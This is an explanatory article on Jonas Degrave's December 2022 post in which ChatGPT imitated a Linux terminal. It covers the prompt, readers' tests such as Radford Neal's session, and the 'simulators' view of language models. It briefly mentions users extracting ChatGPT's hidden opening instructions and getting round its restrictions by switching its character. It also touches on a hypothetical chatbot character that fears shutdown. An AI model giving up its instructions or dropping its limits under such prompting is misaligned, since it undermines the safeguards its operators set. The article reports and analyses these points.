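# Jonas Degrave's "Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT" (December 2022)

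## The post and the session it recorded

*Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* is a short blog post by Jonas Degrave, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind. It appeared within days of OpenAI's public launch of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Degrave asked ChatGPT to behave like the command window of a Linux computer, typed commands into the chat, and received what looked like the output of a working machine. He could apparently store a file and read it back, run small programs, and visit websites, including one with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which he also got to behave like a Linux computer. ChatGPT wrote all of the output as text, with no such computer behind it, and none of the programs actually ran.

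The post was out by 4 December, when the writer David Weinberger commented on it in *Computers inside computers inside computers…* (2022). Weinberger credited the terminal to Frederic Besse, and Degrave opens the post by saying that Besse had told him about the trick that same day. Degrave does not separate the commands Besse had tried from his own additions, so it is safest to credit Besse with the idea and Degrave with the published session. Hackaday's *A VM In An AI* (2022), which describes the session for hobbyist engineers, mentions only Degrave.

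### What ChatGPT could do in its first week

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that OpenAI trained to predict the next piece of text. The model writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text so far, and predicting the next. Before each reply, it rereads the transcript, which is the whole conversation up to that point. The transcript began with a few lines from OpenAI that users did not see, including the current date, a "knowledge cutoff" of September 2021 and a note that web browsing was off. Within a week, users had got ChatGPT to repeat these lines.

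At launch, ChatGPT could only produce text. It could not browse the web or run code until OpenAI gave it tools for both in March 2023.

A terminal is a text window in which a user types commands and a computer prints the results. People who run servers or write software often work in one, commonly on Linux, a free operating system. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer that can actually execute instructions and store data. Degrave's title borrows the term for a ChatGPT session that didn't execute the instructions or store the data.

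### The opening prompt

A prompt is the text a user gives a model to start or steer its output. Degrave's is one paragraph long, and each sentence in it serves a purpose. The post shows the later commands only as screenshots, but they are typed out in LangChain's *ChatGPT Clone*, a documentation page that reruns the example. LangChain is a toolkit for building software around language models. The rerun used a different OpenAI model, so its outputs differ from Degrave's, and the differences are useful.

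Degrave first asks ChatGPT to "act as a Linux terminal". He will type commands, and ChatGPT is to reply with what the terminal should show. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant would, but Degrave gives it a terminal session to continue instead.

He then asks for the output "inside one unique code block, and nothing else". A code block displays text in fixed-width type, so columns line up as they do on a real screen. He next forbids explanations, an instruction ChatGPT needed because it tended to say too much. OpenAI's launch announcement (2022) listed being "often excessively verbose" among the model's known faults. A friendly sentence under a list of files would have spoiled the effect, and its presence in the transcript would have made another more likely.

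The next instruction is "Do not type commands unless I instruct you to do so". A real terminal does not type commands, but a language model can. Manuals and forum posts that record terminal sessions contain both commands and results, so a model that continues such a record can easily write the user's next command too. This happened in LangChain's rerun after the command `cd ~`, which moves the user to the home directory and normally prints nothing. The model repeated the command, added a `pwd` that nobody had typed, and printed a result for it.

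Degrave uses curly brackets {like this} to address ChatGPT in English without ending the simulation. He marks these asides because a real terminal treats every line as a command and would return an error for a request in English. The prompt ends with the first command, `pwd` ("print working directory"), so ChatGPT's first reply had to be terminal output, without an assistant's usual words of agreement.

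### Files that existed only in the conversation

The reply to `pwd` put Degrave in the root directory, the top of a Linux machine's folder tree. He listed the contents of his home directory, which was rather bare. Then he used the brackets to ask for a file of jokes. In LangChain's version, the model wrote out the commands to create a file called jokes.txt and fill it with three old jokes, about a chicken, a fish and a scarecrow. Degrave recognised the jokes in his own file as the ones ChatGPT always told. He asked to see the file, and ChatGPT displayed the jokes.

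Degrave concluded that ChatGPT seemed to understand how file systems work and that Linux machines are stateful, meaning that facts such as which files exist and what they contain persist between commands. Weinberger was delighted by the trick but complained about the post's "casual anthropomorphizing", and this behavior can be described more plainly. A real computer keeps its files on a disk, but ChatGPT had no disk, and the jokes existed only in the transcript. The model had already written them there, and the transcript was part of its input for the next reply, so displaying the file only required copying the right lines from earlier in the conversation.

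Keeping files consistent is impressive for a text predictor, since the prompt doesn't explain what a file is or that its contents should stay the same until somebody changes them. But the machine's only memory was the transcript, so a file lasted only as long as the text about it was passed to the model and the model used it correctly. LangChain's version passed only the two most recent exchanges back to the model each time. By the time of the jokes request, the model no longer received Degrave's opening prompt. It still acted as a terminal, apparently by following the pattern of the last two commands and replies, but it would have had no record of any file that those exchanges didn't mention.

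### Programs that never ran

Degrave next tried a one-line Python program. In LangChain's typed-out version, the program multiplies 6 by 5, adds 3 and prints the result. The model output 33, and Degrave reports that ChatGPT also got his right. No Python interpreter ran either program. A language model can do arithmetic this simple while predicting the text after "Result:", which is a real ability but a different one from running the program.

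The next program prints the first ten prime numbers, and ChatGPT again gave the correct list. The program took about 30 seconds on Degrave's computer and only about 10 seconds on ChatGPT, so he wrote that for some purposes "this virtual machine is already faster than my laptop".

The laptop was slow because the program does far more work than it needs to. Degrave calls it "codegolf", which means writing a program in as few characters as possible, and admits that it is very inefficient. A sensible program would stop at 29, the tenth prime, but this one tests every number from 2 up to 3**10, which is 59,049. It divides each number by the smaller ones in turn, starting from 2, until one divides it evenly, which never happens for a prime. This takes more than 150 million divisions and finds nearly 6,000 primes, of which the program keeps only the first ten.

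ChatGPT performed none of them. The time a language model needs for a reply depends mainly on the reply's length, since each piece of text takes roughly the same amount of computation whatever it is about. This reply was only ten small numbers in square brackets, the start of one of the most familiar sequences in mathematics. The code never uses the word "prime", so the model had to recognise from the program which numbers were wanted, but it could then write them out without working through the divisions. If Degrave had changed 3**10 to 3**20, the correct output would have been the same, and ChatGPT could have written it in the same 10 seconds, but his laptop would have needed well over a thousand years. The laptop would finish first on a program that does almost no work but prints a long text.

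The remark about speed therefore compares 10 seconds of generating plausible text with 30 seconds of doing division. The shortcut is useful only when the answer is right. It was right here, and Degrave could check it because he already knew the answer, but plausible text can't replace running a program whose output nobody can guess.

He then tried Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs and runs it isolated from the rest of the system. His command creates a tiny script, writes a recipe for the package, builds the package and starts it, all to print "Hello from Docker". ChatGPT printed it. In LangChain's typed-out version of the command, the line that goes into the script is missing its closing quotation mark. A real machine would have stopped with a syntax error. The model in the rerun still printed the greeting, because the command makes the intended output clear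 and that output was the most likely text to come next.

Degrave also asked whether the machine had a GPU, the kind of chip that AI researchers use to train models, and ChatGPT answered that it did not. In LangChain's rerun, a similar query produced a full status table for an Nvidia GeForce card, including temperature, memory use and a date in May 2021. Each model wrote something that computers commonly print in response to that command, rather than reporting on real hardware. Once the answer was in the transcript, it became a fact about that particular imaginary machine.

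### An internet with an out-of-date version number

Degrave tested whether the machine was online by using `ping` to contact the BBC. The command sends a small signal to another computer and measures how long the reply takes. The output showed a reply. In LangChain's version, it showed three, each taking exactly 14.945 milliseconds, whereas real reply times over the internet vary a little. The model got the format right but generated the times without measuring anything.

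Degrave then queried GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source software, for the version number of PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning. The reply was 1.12.1, a version released on 5 August 2022. Degrave called this remarkable, since ChatGPT's training data supposedly stopped in September 2021. He jokingly explained that the machine must be in an alternative universe.

The version number ChatGPT gave was too new for its stated training data, but it cannot have come from a live connection. PyTorch's release list dates version 1.13 to 28 October, about five weeks before the session, so a real query for the latest version would have returned 1.13.

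OpenAI's statements cast doubt on Hackaday's assumption that the model learned of PyTorch 1.12.1 in training, which Hackaday dated to the summer of 2022. According to the trade publication AIwire (2022), OpenAI described GPT-3.5, the series of models behind ChatGPT, as trained on text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that the model from which it made ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022. For a later model in the series, OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page still lists a cutoff of 1 September 2021. If these dates are right, the underlying model was complete months before PyTorch 1.12.1 came out.

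This timeline has a gap, though, because OpenAI fine-tuned that model before releasing it, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked the model's replies. OpenAI gave no dates for this material, but some of it could well come from the summer or autumn of 2022. The model could have learned the number from a conversation about installing PyTorch, although that would be a weak basis for a firm memory.

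The other possible explanation is that the model guessed. OpenAI's hidden opening lines gave it the current date, which was a reason to write a version number later than any in the training data. PyTorch's numbering is also easy to continue. Version 1.11 came out in March 2022, 1.12 in June and 1.13 in October, and small repairs add a third digit. A model that had seen the earlier part of the series might reach 1.12.1 with only moderate luck. It also matters that Degrave reported only one reply. If that reply had been 1.11.2, which is not on PyTorch's list of versions, it would have been another of the model's amusing inventions and would not have needed explaining.

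Repeated trials could have separated the two explanations. If the model had retained the number, the same query in fresh conversations should have repeatedly returned 1.12.1, and questions about other software from mid-2022 should also have produced correct numbers, whereas guesses should have varied. Degrave's post contains no such trials, and ChatGPT has since switched to other models. OpenAI's dates favour the guess, but only slightly.

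Degrave next opened Lynx, a browser that shows web pages as plain text inside a terminal. Lynx was well suited to this because its pages have no pictures or layout, so a language model can write them from top to bottom. ChatGPT made up the pages, as it had made up the ping results.

### The chatbot called Assistant

Once the virtual machine had a web to browse, Degrave wondered whether ChatGPT was "aware of its own existence". He had the machine connect to the web address where people use ChatGPT. The reply described a page with a large language model named Assistant, trained by OpenAI, waiting for messages in a chat box. Degrave knew that ChatGPT also called itself Assistant, and he asked whether it had guessed that it was the system behind that address.

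ChatGPT probably didn't have to guess the name "Assistant". The hidden opening lines that users recovered that week begin with the sentence "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI", and LangChain's imitation of ChatGPT opens with the same sentence. ChatGPT could have made the lines up, as it made up web pages, but they are very likely genuine, because one user who worded the request in two different ways got exactly the same text, and another quoted the same opening in March 2023. If so, the name was at the top of the transcript throughout Degrave's session, and the description on the imaginary page is close to a copy of that first sentence. ChatGPT also often repeated the phrase elsewhere, and OpenAI gave its habit of restating that it is a language model trained by OpenAI as an example of its overused expressions.

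The address contains both "openai" and "chat", so a chatbot from OpenAI is the obvious thing to find there, and the transcript already included a description of one. Degrave takes the episode to show that ChatGPT "understands" that a model like itself might be at that address, and that it should answer there as it would anywhere else. He is partly right, since the model did connect the address with the description, even though ChatGPT had no public website when OpenAI collected most of the training data. But the address and the description already shared a company name, so connecting them was a small step and is weak evidence that the model was aware of anything.

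Degrave asked the imaginary chatbot what artificial intelligence means. He sent the question with `curl`, a command that exchanges data with a web server, and wrapped it in JSON, a plain-text format for passing data between programs. ChatGPT wrote the reply as the words of a chatbot on a website that a terminal had contacted, and the reply contained a sound explanation of the term. This is less surprising than the setting makes it seem, because ChatGPT would have given much the same explanation to anyone who asked it directly.

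In the last step, Degrave sent the imaginary Assistant the same request he had begun with, to act as a Linux terminal, and it did so. The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in a blog note also titled *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, described this stage as getting ChatGPT to "hallucinate" replies from imagined versions of itself. "Hallucinate" is the usual word for a model making things up.

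The arrangement nominally has four layers: ChatGPT, a terminal, a chatbot on a website, and another terminal. When engineers run one real virtual machine inside another, everything in the inner machine slows down because the outer one has to do work for it. Degrave's session had no such slowdown. The model read one transcript and wrote one reply, so the inner terminal's output took no longer to write than any other text of the same length.

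## How readers received and tested it

Readers found the post quickly. On 4 December, in *Computers inside computers inside computers…*, Weinberger compared the session to a computer built inside the video game Minecraft and programmed to play Minecraft. That afternoon dyslexictraveler (2022) started *ChatGPT*, a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, and within half an hour a commenter mentioned the "nested virtual machine experiment". The commenter thought ChatGPT was terrible at science questions but admitted that the experiment was interesting. On 5 December Willison recommended the post for its "surprisingly realistic results", and Changelog Media's podcast for software developers led with it in *Building a VM inside ChatGPT, Advent of Code 2022, webdev Liam Neeson* (2022).

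The press correctly understood that ChatGPT was imitating a Linux machine. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine* described this accurately in its title, and suggested that ChatGPT had learned to do it from Linux manuals and records of real terminal sessions. On 10 December Hackaday called the machine an illusion, wondered when someone would get it to run a fake cryptocurrency miner as a joke, and warned readers not to fall for the hype. But the same article wrongly said that the AI "could run shell scripts".

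Weinberger complained in one line about anthropomorphic language and gave no examples, but Degrave's post does refer to ChatGPT's "mind" and "imagination". Much of this is joking, as is the talk of an alternative universe. The claim that ChatGPT "understands" file systems is more serious. It leads people to expect that files will stay correct under less ordinary commands than displaying a list of jokes, an expectation that a few readers tested.

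On 13 December 2022, a user named Kenoubi asked on the discussion forum LessWrong, "Is the ChatGPT-simulated Linux virtual machine real?" (mirrored at GreaterWrong, 2022). Kenoubi suspected that Degrave had either used an actual Linux machine or picked the best results from a great many attempts. ChatGPT was overloaded, so Kenoubi couldn't try the simulation and asked people who had tried it to say where it failed. The question drew seven comments, one of which contained a complete session.

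### The conversation as memory

Another LessWrong user, Lone Pine, replied that ChatGPT was role-playing a virtual machine. Lone Pine compared it to a friend who plays the computer in a game without taking notes on which files you have created, and so makes mistakes a real machine wouldn't. The comparison is good, but it leaves out the transcript, which contained every command and output.

If c₁, c₂ and so on are the commands, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs, then ChatGPT's output number *t* is a draw from

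*p*(oₜ | prompt, c₁, o₁, …, cₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, cₜ)

The model assigns a probability to each possible output, given the prompt, all earlier commands and outputs, and the new command. It then picks somewhat at random among the likely pieces of text, so two users could type the same commands and get different simulated machines. LangChain turned this randomness off for its rerun.

A virtual machine works differently:

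(sₜ, oₜ) = *f*(sₜ₋₁, cₜ)

Here *s* is the state, and *f* is a fixed set of rules that turns the current state and the new command into the next state and an output. The machine needs no record of earlier commands, because their effects are already in the state. The Minecraft computer in Weinberger's comparison works this way. Blocks hold the computer's state and the game's rules update it, so it really does compute, though very slowly.

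The difference matters when a file changes. Suppose a user saves a file, edits it twice and displays it. A virtual machine replaces the old contents with each edit, so it displays the only version it has. ChatGPT's transcript still contains the original text and the commands that changed it, so the model has to work out the newest version from them. Degrave's file of jokes had only one version, so he didn't run into this problem.

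ChatGPT therefore had a complete record of the session but no separate list of the current files, and the record became harder to use as it grew. In dyslexictraveler's MetaFilter thread, BungaDunga described the same problem in text adventures, where the player types actions and reads what happens. BungaDunga found that ChatGPT kept track of the player's possessions and location very well but became confused as the game went on.

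### Radford Neal's session

The complete session came from the statistician Radford Neal, who had typed more than 80 commands into ChatGPT on 4 December. He used his own prompt, which asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a terminal window and respond as it thought a Linux computer would.

At the start of his test, Neal asked for the contents of his home directory, but ChatGPT listed the folders that belong at the top level of a Linux system. It printed the same line in each of its next five replies, even after `cd`, which changes folders and normally prints nothing. Each time the line appeared in the transcript, ChatGPT became more likely to repeat it.

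The session improved when Neal switched to the administrator's account. The table shows some of what followed, with the correct results worked out from the commands.

| What Neal's command does | Correct result | ChatGPT's result |
|---|---|---|
| Display a file in which he had stored "hi there" | hi there | hi there |
| Count that file's lines, words and bytes | 1, 2, 9 | 1, 2, 10 |
| Calculate 5+7, reading the sum from a file | 12 | 5+7, then 12 |
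| Give the same answer in base 5 | 22 | 12, then 32 |
| List the numbers from 7 to 22 and keep those containing a 1 | 10 to 19, and 21 | 11, 17, 21 |
| Change h to g in a C program that prints "ho ho", then compile and run it | go go | go go |
| Move the compiled program to another folder and run it there | go go | go go |
| Join the first 15 bytes of a C program to a new ending, then compile and run it | veeeeely | go veeeeely |
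| Count down from 6 to 3, skipping the second number | 6, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Sort the contents of files a, b, c and d, which contain A, X, T and H | A, H, T, X | A, H, T, X |
| Display files a, a, c, b, d, d | A, A, T, X, H, H | AA, CT, B, HD, HD |
| Sort the contents of files a, b, b, c, c, d | A, H, T, T, X, X | A, B, B, C, C, D |

The C program is the most impressive success. Programs in C must be compiled, or translated into machine instructions, before they can run. Neal sent a one-line program through `tr`, which replaces one character with another, saved the result, and asked ChatGPT to compile and run it. No compiler ran, and ChatGPT is unlikely to have memorised this example from a manual. To write "go go", it had to make the replacement in the right text and use the altered version in the later commands. Neal later moved a compiled copy to another folder. ChatGPT gave an error when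 he tried the old location and printed "go go" when he tried the new one.

Neal wasn't too surprised that ChatGPT could keep track of file contents, since it could already follow the values of variables in programs, if a bit unreliably. He also said OpenAI might have trained it specifically for this task, but he had no evidence of that, and the errors suggest that any such training was limited.

The strangest error is "go veeeeely". Neal used `dd`, a command that copies an exact number of bytes, to take the first 15 characters of the program, `main(){printf("`, which end just before the text it prints. He then added a new ending that began with "veeeeely", so the new program should have printed only that word. ChatGPT's version kept three extra characters, "go" and a space. These came from an old version of the file that was still in the transcript. Neal had since replaced it with one that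 printed "Ho Ho", so correctly copying 18 characters from the current file would have produced "Ho veeeeely".

Once ChatGPT had made this mistake, it kept to it. When Neal displayed the new program's source code, the code contained "go veeeeely" too.

Language models generally have trouble counting characters because they process text in chunks, often whole words, so the number of letters in a word is not directly available to them. Kenoubi mentioned this as a reason to expect them to be poor at imitating terminals. It probably also explains the miscount of "hi there", which has eight characters, or nine with the newline at the end. ChatGPT also reported the copying speed of `dd` as 0.2 kilobytes per second, when its own figures for the size and time give about 240.

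ChatGPT made another kind of mistake with the four one-letter files. It sorted their contents correctly when Neal named the files in the order a, b, c, d, and again a little later. When he changed the order and repeated some files, it mixed up the files' names with their contents. "CT", for example, joins the name of file c to its contents, T. For the last command in the table, it printed only the names, in capitals. A real machine can't make this mistake, because it stores names and contents separately and uses the name to look up the contents. In the transcript, they are all single letters close together, and the model has to keep track of which name goes with which contents.

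When Neal asked for the jumbled list again, but sorted, ChatGPT correctly sorted its own wrong answer. Kenoubi thought a language model was especially likely to make this kind of error. It also means that repeating a question in the same conversation is a poor test, because the model can copy its earlier answer. This may be why Neal got 5, 4, 3 both times he entered the countdown loop.

ChatGPT got the loop wrong because running it requires several small steps, and ChatGPT wrote only the final output. On each pass, the program prints x unless a second number, y, is zero, and then lowers both by one. Since x starts at 6 and y at 1, y is zero on the second pass, when x is 5, so the program should print 6, 4, 3. ChatGPT skipped the first number instead of the second. It did the same when Neal started the loop at 7, giving 6, 5, 4, 3 instead of 7, 5, 4, 3. Both replies had the right number of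 lines, so they would look correct to anyone who didn't work through the program.

The search for numbers containing a 1 went wrong in a similar way. Eleven numbers between 7 and 22 qualify. The three that ChatGPT gave were correct, but it left out the other eight. When Neal extended the range down to 1, it gave 1, 11 and 21, which are the numbers ending in 1. A program applies the same test to every number, whereas ChatGPT wrote a list that looked like the result of such a test. The base-5 answer is an arithmetic error. Twelve is 22 in base 5 (two fives and two ones), and ChatGPT got only the last digit right. The stray "5+7" above the correct answer of 12 is a formatting mistake, since the calculator program doesn't print an expression that it reads from a file.

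Neal remarked that ChatGPT's calendar for 1926 wasn't quite right. Eight of the twelve months begin on the correct day of the week, but March, July, August and December don't. For example, June ends on a Wednesday and July begins on a Saturday. Each month looks normal on its own, but a program would have carried the day of the week over from one month to the next.

ChatGPT sometimes gave Neal what he evidently wanted when a real machine would not have. It ran his compiled program when he typed `a.out`, although most Linux systems require `./a.out` to run a program in the current folder. When he tried to sort four letters on one line, ChatGPT put them in alphabetical order on separate lines. The real `sort` command arranges whole lines, so it would have left them unchanged. This helpfulness makes a demonstration go smoothly, but it would mislead a programmer who relied on ChatGPT to check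 whether commands work.

ChatGPT also lost files. When Neal listed his working folder, the output left out x and y, the two oldest files in it, which he hadn't used for more than 30 commands. ChatGPT could take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the commands that created the files may have dropped out of its input, as older commands do by design in LangChain's rerun. Or the commands may still have been in the input and ChatGPT left the files out anyway. The transcript doesn't show which happened. ChatGPT still printed "Ho Ho" for one compiled program 28 commands after Neal had created it, but he had run the program several times in between, so the transcript contained more recent copies of that output.

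The session ended when ChatGPT failed to display a file and gave an error message, which was caused by a fault in a real computer, not the simulated one.

The LessWrong commenter Kenoubi thought that ChatGPT had probably learned mostly from help articles and tutorials, and that a language model that learned from an actual terminal might get a lot further. Researchers now test directly how well models simulate a terminal, and *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) includes a prompt for predicting a terminal's exact next state.

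### Whether Degrave had picked the best results

Neal's session dispels most of Kenoubi's suspicion. Neal was certainly not using a real Linux machine, because one would not have produced these errors, yet ChatGPT still gave him long runs of convincing output. He also posted the bad start and the wrong answers, so selective posting can't explain his successes. Degrave therefore didn't need a hidden computer to get his results.

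Degrave also didn't need many attempts, because most of the replies in his post had no single correct answer. An imaginary machine may or may not have a GPU, its home directory can contain almost anything, and an invented web page can't be called wrong. Only the stored jokes, the two Python programs, the Docker greeting and the PyTorch version could clearly fail, and the PyTorch version was wrong as a report from the real internet. The others required only text that was already in the transcript, very simple arithmetic, or a famous sequence of numbers. Neal tried much harder tasks, such as counting bytes and following a loop, which account for many of the errors he found.

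Some milder selection is still likely. Degrave published one session and did not report how many attempts he made or whether he left anything out. Besse had tried the trick before him and may have improved the prompt. People are also more likely to blog about a session that works than about one that doesn't.

Others had the most trouble reproducing the internet connection. The LessWrong user tailcalled got some of the basic commands to work, but not the connection. Tailcalled's girlfriend had the same trouble until she looked up a website's numerical address and connected to that instead of the name. On a real computer, this would suggest a fault in the system that translates names into addresses. ChatGPT had no real internet connection, so her new wording must have made a successful reply more likely. OpenAI had told ChatGPT in hidden opening lines that browsing was off, which may have made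 refusals and error messages more likely.

By January 2023, the GitHub user pandaninjas was sharing an adapted version of Degrave's prompt. It told ChatGPT to pretend there was a file system and to "emulate network requests", while acknowledging that ChatGPT couldn't make real ones. The added instructions suggest that the original prompt no longer worked reliably, or never had for this user.

LangChain also reran Degrave's steps on a different model. Nearly all of them worked, but the model gave PyTorch's version as 1.8.1, where Degrave had got 1.12.1. Version 1.8.1 was the newest on 15 May 2021, the date in the imaginary GPU's status table, which was still in the model's input when it answered. The model may have matched the version to that date, although 1.8.1 could also just have been common in its training data. Neal's file listings are dated 4 December, the actual day of his session,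 which ChatGPT very probably took from OpenAI's hidden opening lines. Both cases somewhat support the idea that Degrave's version number was a guess based on the date.

The rerun failed at Degrave's last step, which was to open a terminal inside the imaginary chatbot. That terminal should have answered `pwd` with the name of a folder, but the model wrote the placeholder "/current/working/directory".

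## The post and the idea of language models as simulators

LangChain's rerun ended with the placeholder "/current/working/directory", which would be normal in a manual but not on a working computer. This raises the question of what a language model is imitating when it writes terminal output. *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, offers a way to think about this. It appeared on 2 September 2022, three months before Degrave's post, when janus worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. Degrave's post doesn't mention the essay, and readers connected the two only later.

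### A rule and the things it produces

The essay starts from how developers train a language model. The model reads the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Its penalty is

−log *p*(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the piece that really came next. The penalty is zero if the model gave that piece a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. Over many texts, the model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. The formula doesn't reward truth, obedience or any effect on the world. If people usually write something false at a certain point, the model does well to predict the false thing.

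The model writes by applying the same learned rule to produce each new piece of text. janus compares this rule to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking a test, but nobody blames the laws for a wrong answer, since another student under the same laws may get it right. janus therefore distinguishes the simulator, the model seen as a general rule for continuing any text, from the simulacra, the particular characters and things that appear in the text.

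Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly discussed agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions truthfully, genies that carry out commands, and tools built for one task. janus argued that a language model can imitate all of these without being any of them. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. Such a model can also simulate things with no goals, such as rocks and the weather. janus also pointed out that many predictions in training, such as the year in a timestamp, have nothing to do with anyone's goals.

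### Why a terminal is a clear example

Most of the simulacra in janus's essay are people, which makes it easy to confuse the model with the character it simulates, as janus wanted readers not to do. If a model writes a convincing villain, a reader may wonder whether the model itself is villainous. The terminal in Degrave's post doesn't invite this confusion, because a terminal has no opinions or wishes and closes on command. To simulate one, the model has to continue its regularities, for example that `pwd` prints the name of a folder and that a saved file keeps its contents.

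Degrave's terminal also displayed a website with a chatbot on it. In janus's account, ChatGPT used one rule to continue one text that contained both the terminal and the chatbot. This is simpler than treating ChatGPT as an actor playing a machine that shows another actor's words.

The essay describes learned simulations as "partially observed and lazily-rendered". The text in the model's context specifies only a few facts, and the model fills in more as they are needed. Degrave's home directory had no contents until he listed it, whereas a virtual machine has to store every file before anyone can list it.

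An appendix compares language models with several other systems, including physics, the city-building game SimCity and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. All of these carry a situation forward in time, but of the four, only the language model treats its input as "partial evidence" about the situation, while the others apply their rules to it. A virtual machine, which janus doesn't list, belongs with SimCity. It runs a command exactly as written, while ChatGPT uses the command as evidence of what kind of session this is and what would appear next. This explains why the simulated machines sometimes accepted commands that should have failed, such as the Docker command with a missing quotation mark.

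Latent Space's podcast episode *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024) placed Degrave's post in a line of "simulative AI" that began with text games. In the episode, Karan Malhotra of Nous Research demonstrated a prompt that makes Anthropic's Claude 3 imitate a command line. Malhotra chose a command line to push the assistant into the background and talk "directly" to what Malhotra liked to consider the simulator behind it.

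That qualification is needed because direct contact with the simulator is impossible in janus's account. The model can only act by simulating something, so a command line presented as the simulator is another simulacrum. Claude wrote the command line's menus the same way ChatGPT wrote Degrave's web pages.

### The nested Assistant and self-knowledge

In early 2023, bloggers applied janus's idea to ChatGPT. They said OpenAI had taken a model that could continue any text and trained it to continue almost everything as one character, a polite and helpful assistant. In their view, users who got round ChatGPT's restrictions had switched it to a different character. Degrave's prompt made a similar switch, but to a Linux terminal rather than a character.

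Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop the idea more carefully in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They want to keep everyday words like "believes" without implying that a chatbot has a human mind, so they apply such words to the role rather than the model. They also point out that the comparison with acting is flawed, because an actor usually knows the part in advance, while a language model's part takes shape only as the conversation goes on.

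Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an example. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the other player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers, and if the player regenerates the reply, it may name a different one that also fits. They therefore say that the model keeps a "superposition" of possible objects, or of possible characters, which shrinks with every answer.

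Degrave's question about the GPU worked in the same way. Until he asked, the transcript was consistent with a machine with or without a GPU. ChatGPT's answer ruled out a machine with one. If he had regenerated the reply, he might have got a graphics card, as LangChain did from a different model.

The chatbot on the imaginary website is a harder case because the character closely resembled the system writing it. Degrave thought ChatGPT had worked out that the chatbot should answer as ChatGPT itself would. But he asked about artificial intelligence in general, which an encyclopedia can also define, so a good definition shows only that the model had learned about the subject. The reply would show self-knowledge only if it depended on facts about the system writing it.

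The session gives a reason to doubt that it did. OpenAI very probably told the model, in hidden opening lines, that browsing was off, yet the model wrote that the machine was online. A machine in a story can be online when ChatGPT isn't, so this wasn't a contradiction, but it means the scene determined what the model wrote about the internet, not the model's real situation. The scene also called for a chatbot that could explain AI. Most likely, then, ChatGPT wrote text that fitted the scene and needed no knowledge of itself to do so.

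Degrave could have tested this by sending the imaginary browser to a rival company's chatbot. If ChatGPT had given that chatbot a different name and maker but defined it equally well, the first reply would be little evidence of self-recognition.

The word "I" raises the same problem. Shanahan and colleagues ask what a chatbot would try to protect if it played a character that feared being shut down. It might protect the hardware, the process that serves all users at once, or only the current conversation. Degrave's session adds another possibility, a chatbot that existed only in a few lines of the transcript. If that chatbot had written "I am a large language model", the sentence would have been true of ChatGPT and would also have fitted the fictional website, so a reader couldn't have told from the words alone whether "I" meant ChatGPT or the fictional chatbot.

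None of this proves that ChatGPT had no knowledge of itself. In a critical review of *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka complained that readers had used the essay to rule out a model having any awareness of its own situation. Habryka thought models trained on human feedback clearly have some. ChatGPT may have had some too, but the imaginary website is poor evidence of it.

### Whether the model simulates anything internally

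Habryka objected mainly to the word "simulator", which suggests a process that gets its results by moving a system forward step by step. Habryka doubted that language models work like this, and took an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The person who made the list chose 101 and 103 and multiplied them to get 10,403, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to find its factors, which is harder, and practically impossible when the primes are large. Repeating the writer's steps doesn't help, because the writer started with the primes.

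Terminal output is also difficult to simulate because it shows a program's result but not the steps that led to it. A model must either track those steps internally or guess from how such output usually looks. ChatGPT's wrong answer to Neal's countdown loop suggests that it guessed.

Two defenders of the essay, Charlie Steiner and Joe Collman, replied that Habryka was wrong about where the simulation happens. On their reading, the simulated world is the text, and each step of the simulation adds one piece to it. The essay claims little or nothing about what happens inside the model as it selects that piece. This reading fits Degrave's session well, since a computer appeared in the text and nothing suggests that there was another inside the model. Collman still preferred to say that GPT "currently produces simulations", because "GPT is a simulator" sounds like a claim about its inner workings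 and future behavior.

The defence makes the idea harder to refute but also less informative. Habryka objected that almost any system that works in repeated steps would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Steiner answered that AlphaZero, if shown the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, would not continue like Carlsen. AlphaZero looks for the best move whoever played the earlier ones, but a language model continues in the manner of the text it receives. Steiner admitted that the simulator idea is no more accurate than "next-token prediction" (a token is a piece of text), but he defended the idea as a useful shorthand.

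The shorthand is useful for the terminal. Rohin Shah, another commenter, suggested a rule of thumb for predicting what a language model will write: identify the real process that most likely produced the text so far, then predict what that process would produce next. Shah knew that this rule isn't literally true, since a model can't always do what the real process did.

Terminal text has at least two likely sources, a Linux computer and a person writing a tutorial about Linux. The computer rejects a mistyped command, but the tutorial writer may miss the typo and show the intended output anyway. The Docker greeting and the placeholder folder look like the tutorial writer's work. A simulated terminal should therefore be best at commands that people often write about, and too forgiving of mistakes. Thinking of the model as a next-token predictor leads to the same expectation, but only after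 considering where the tokens came from.

### Whether training an assistant changes the answer

Shah's rule applied only to base models, which are language models before any further training, and ChatGPT wasn't one. janus had considered models that follow instructions, and treated instruction-following as one of many patterns a simulator can produce. Shanahan and colleagues, who also wrote mainly about base models, were more cautious. They warned that after further training the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down". If a model nearly always produces the same character, there is less reason to discuss the simulator and the character separately.

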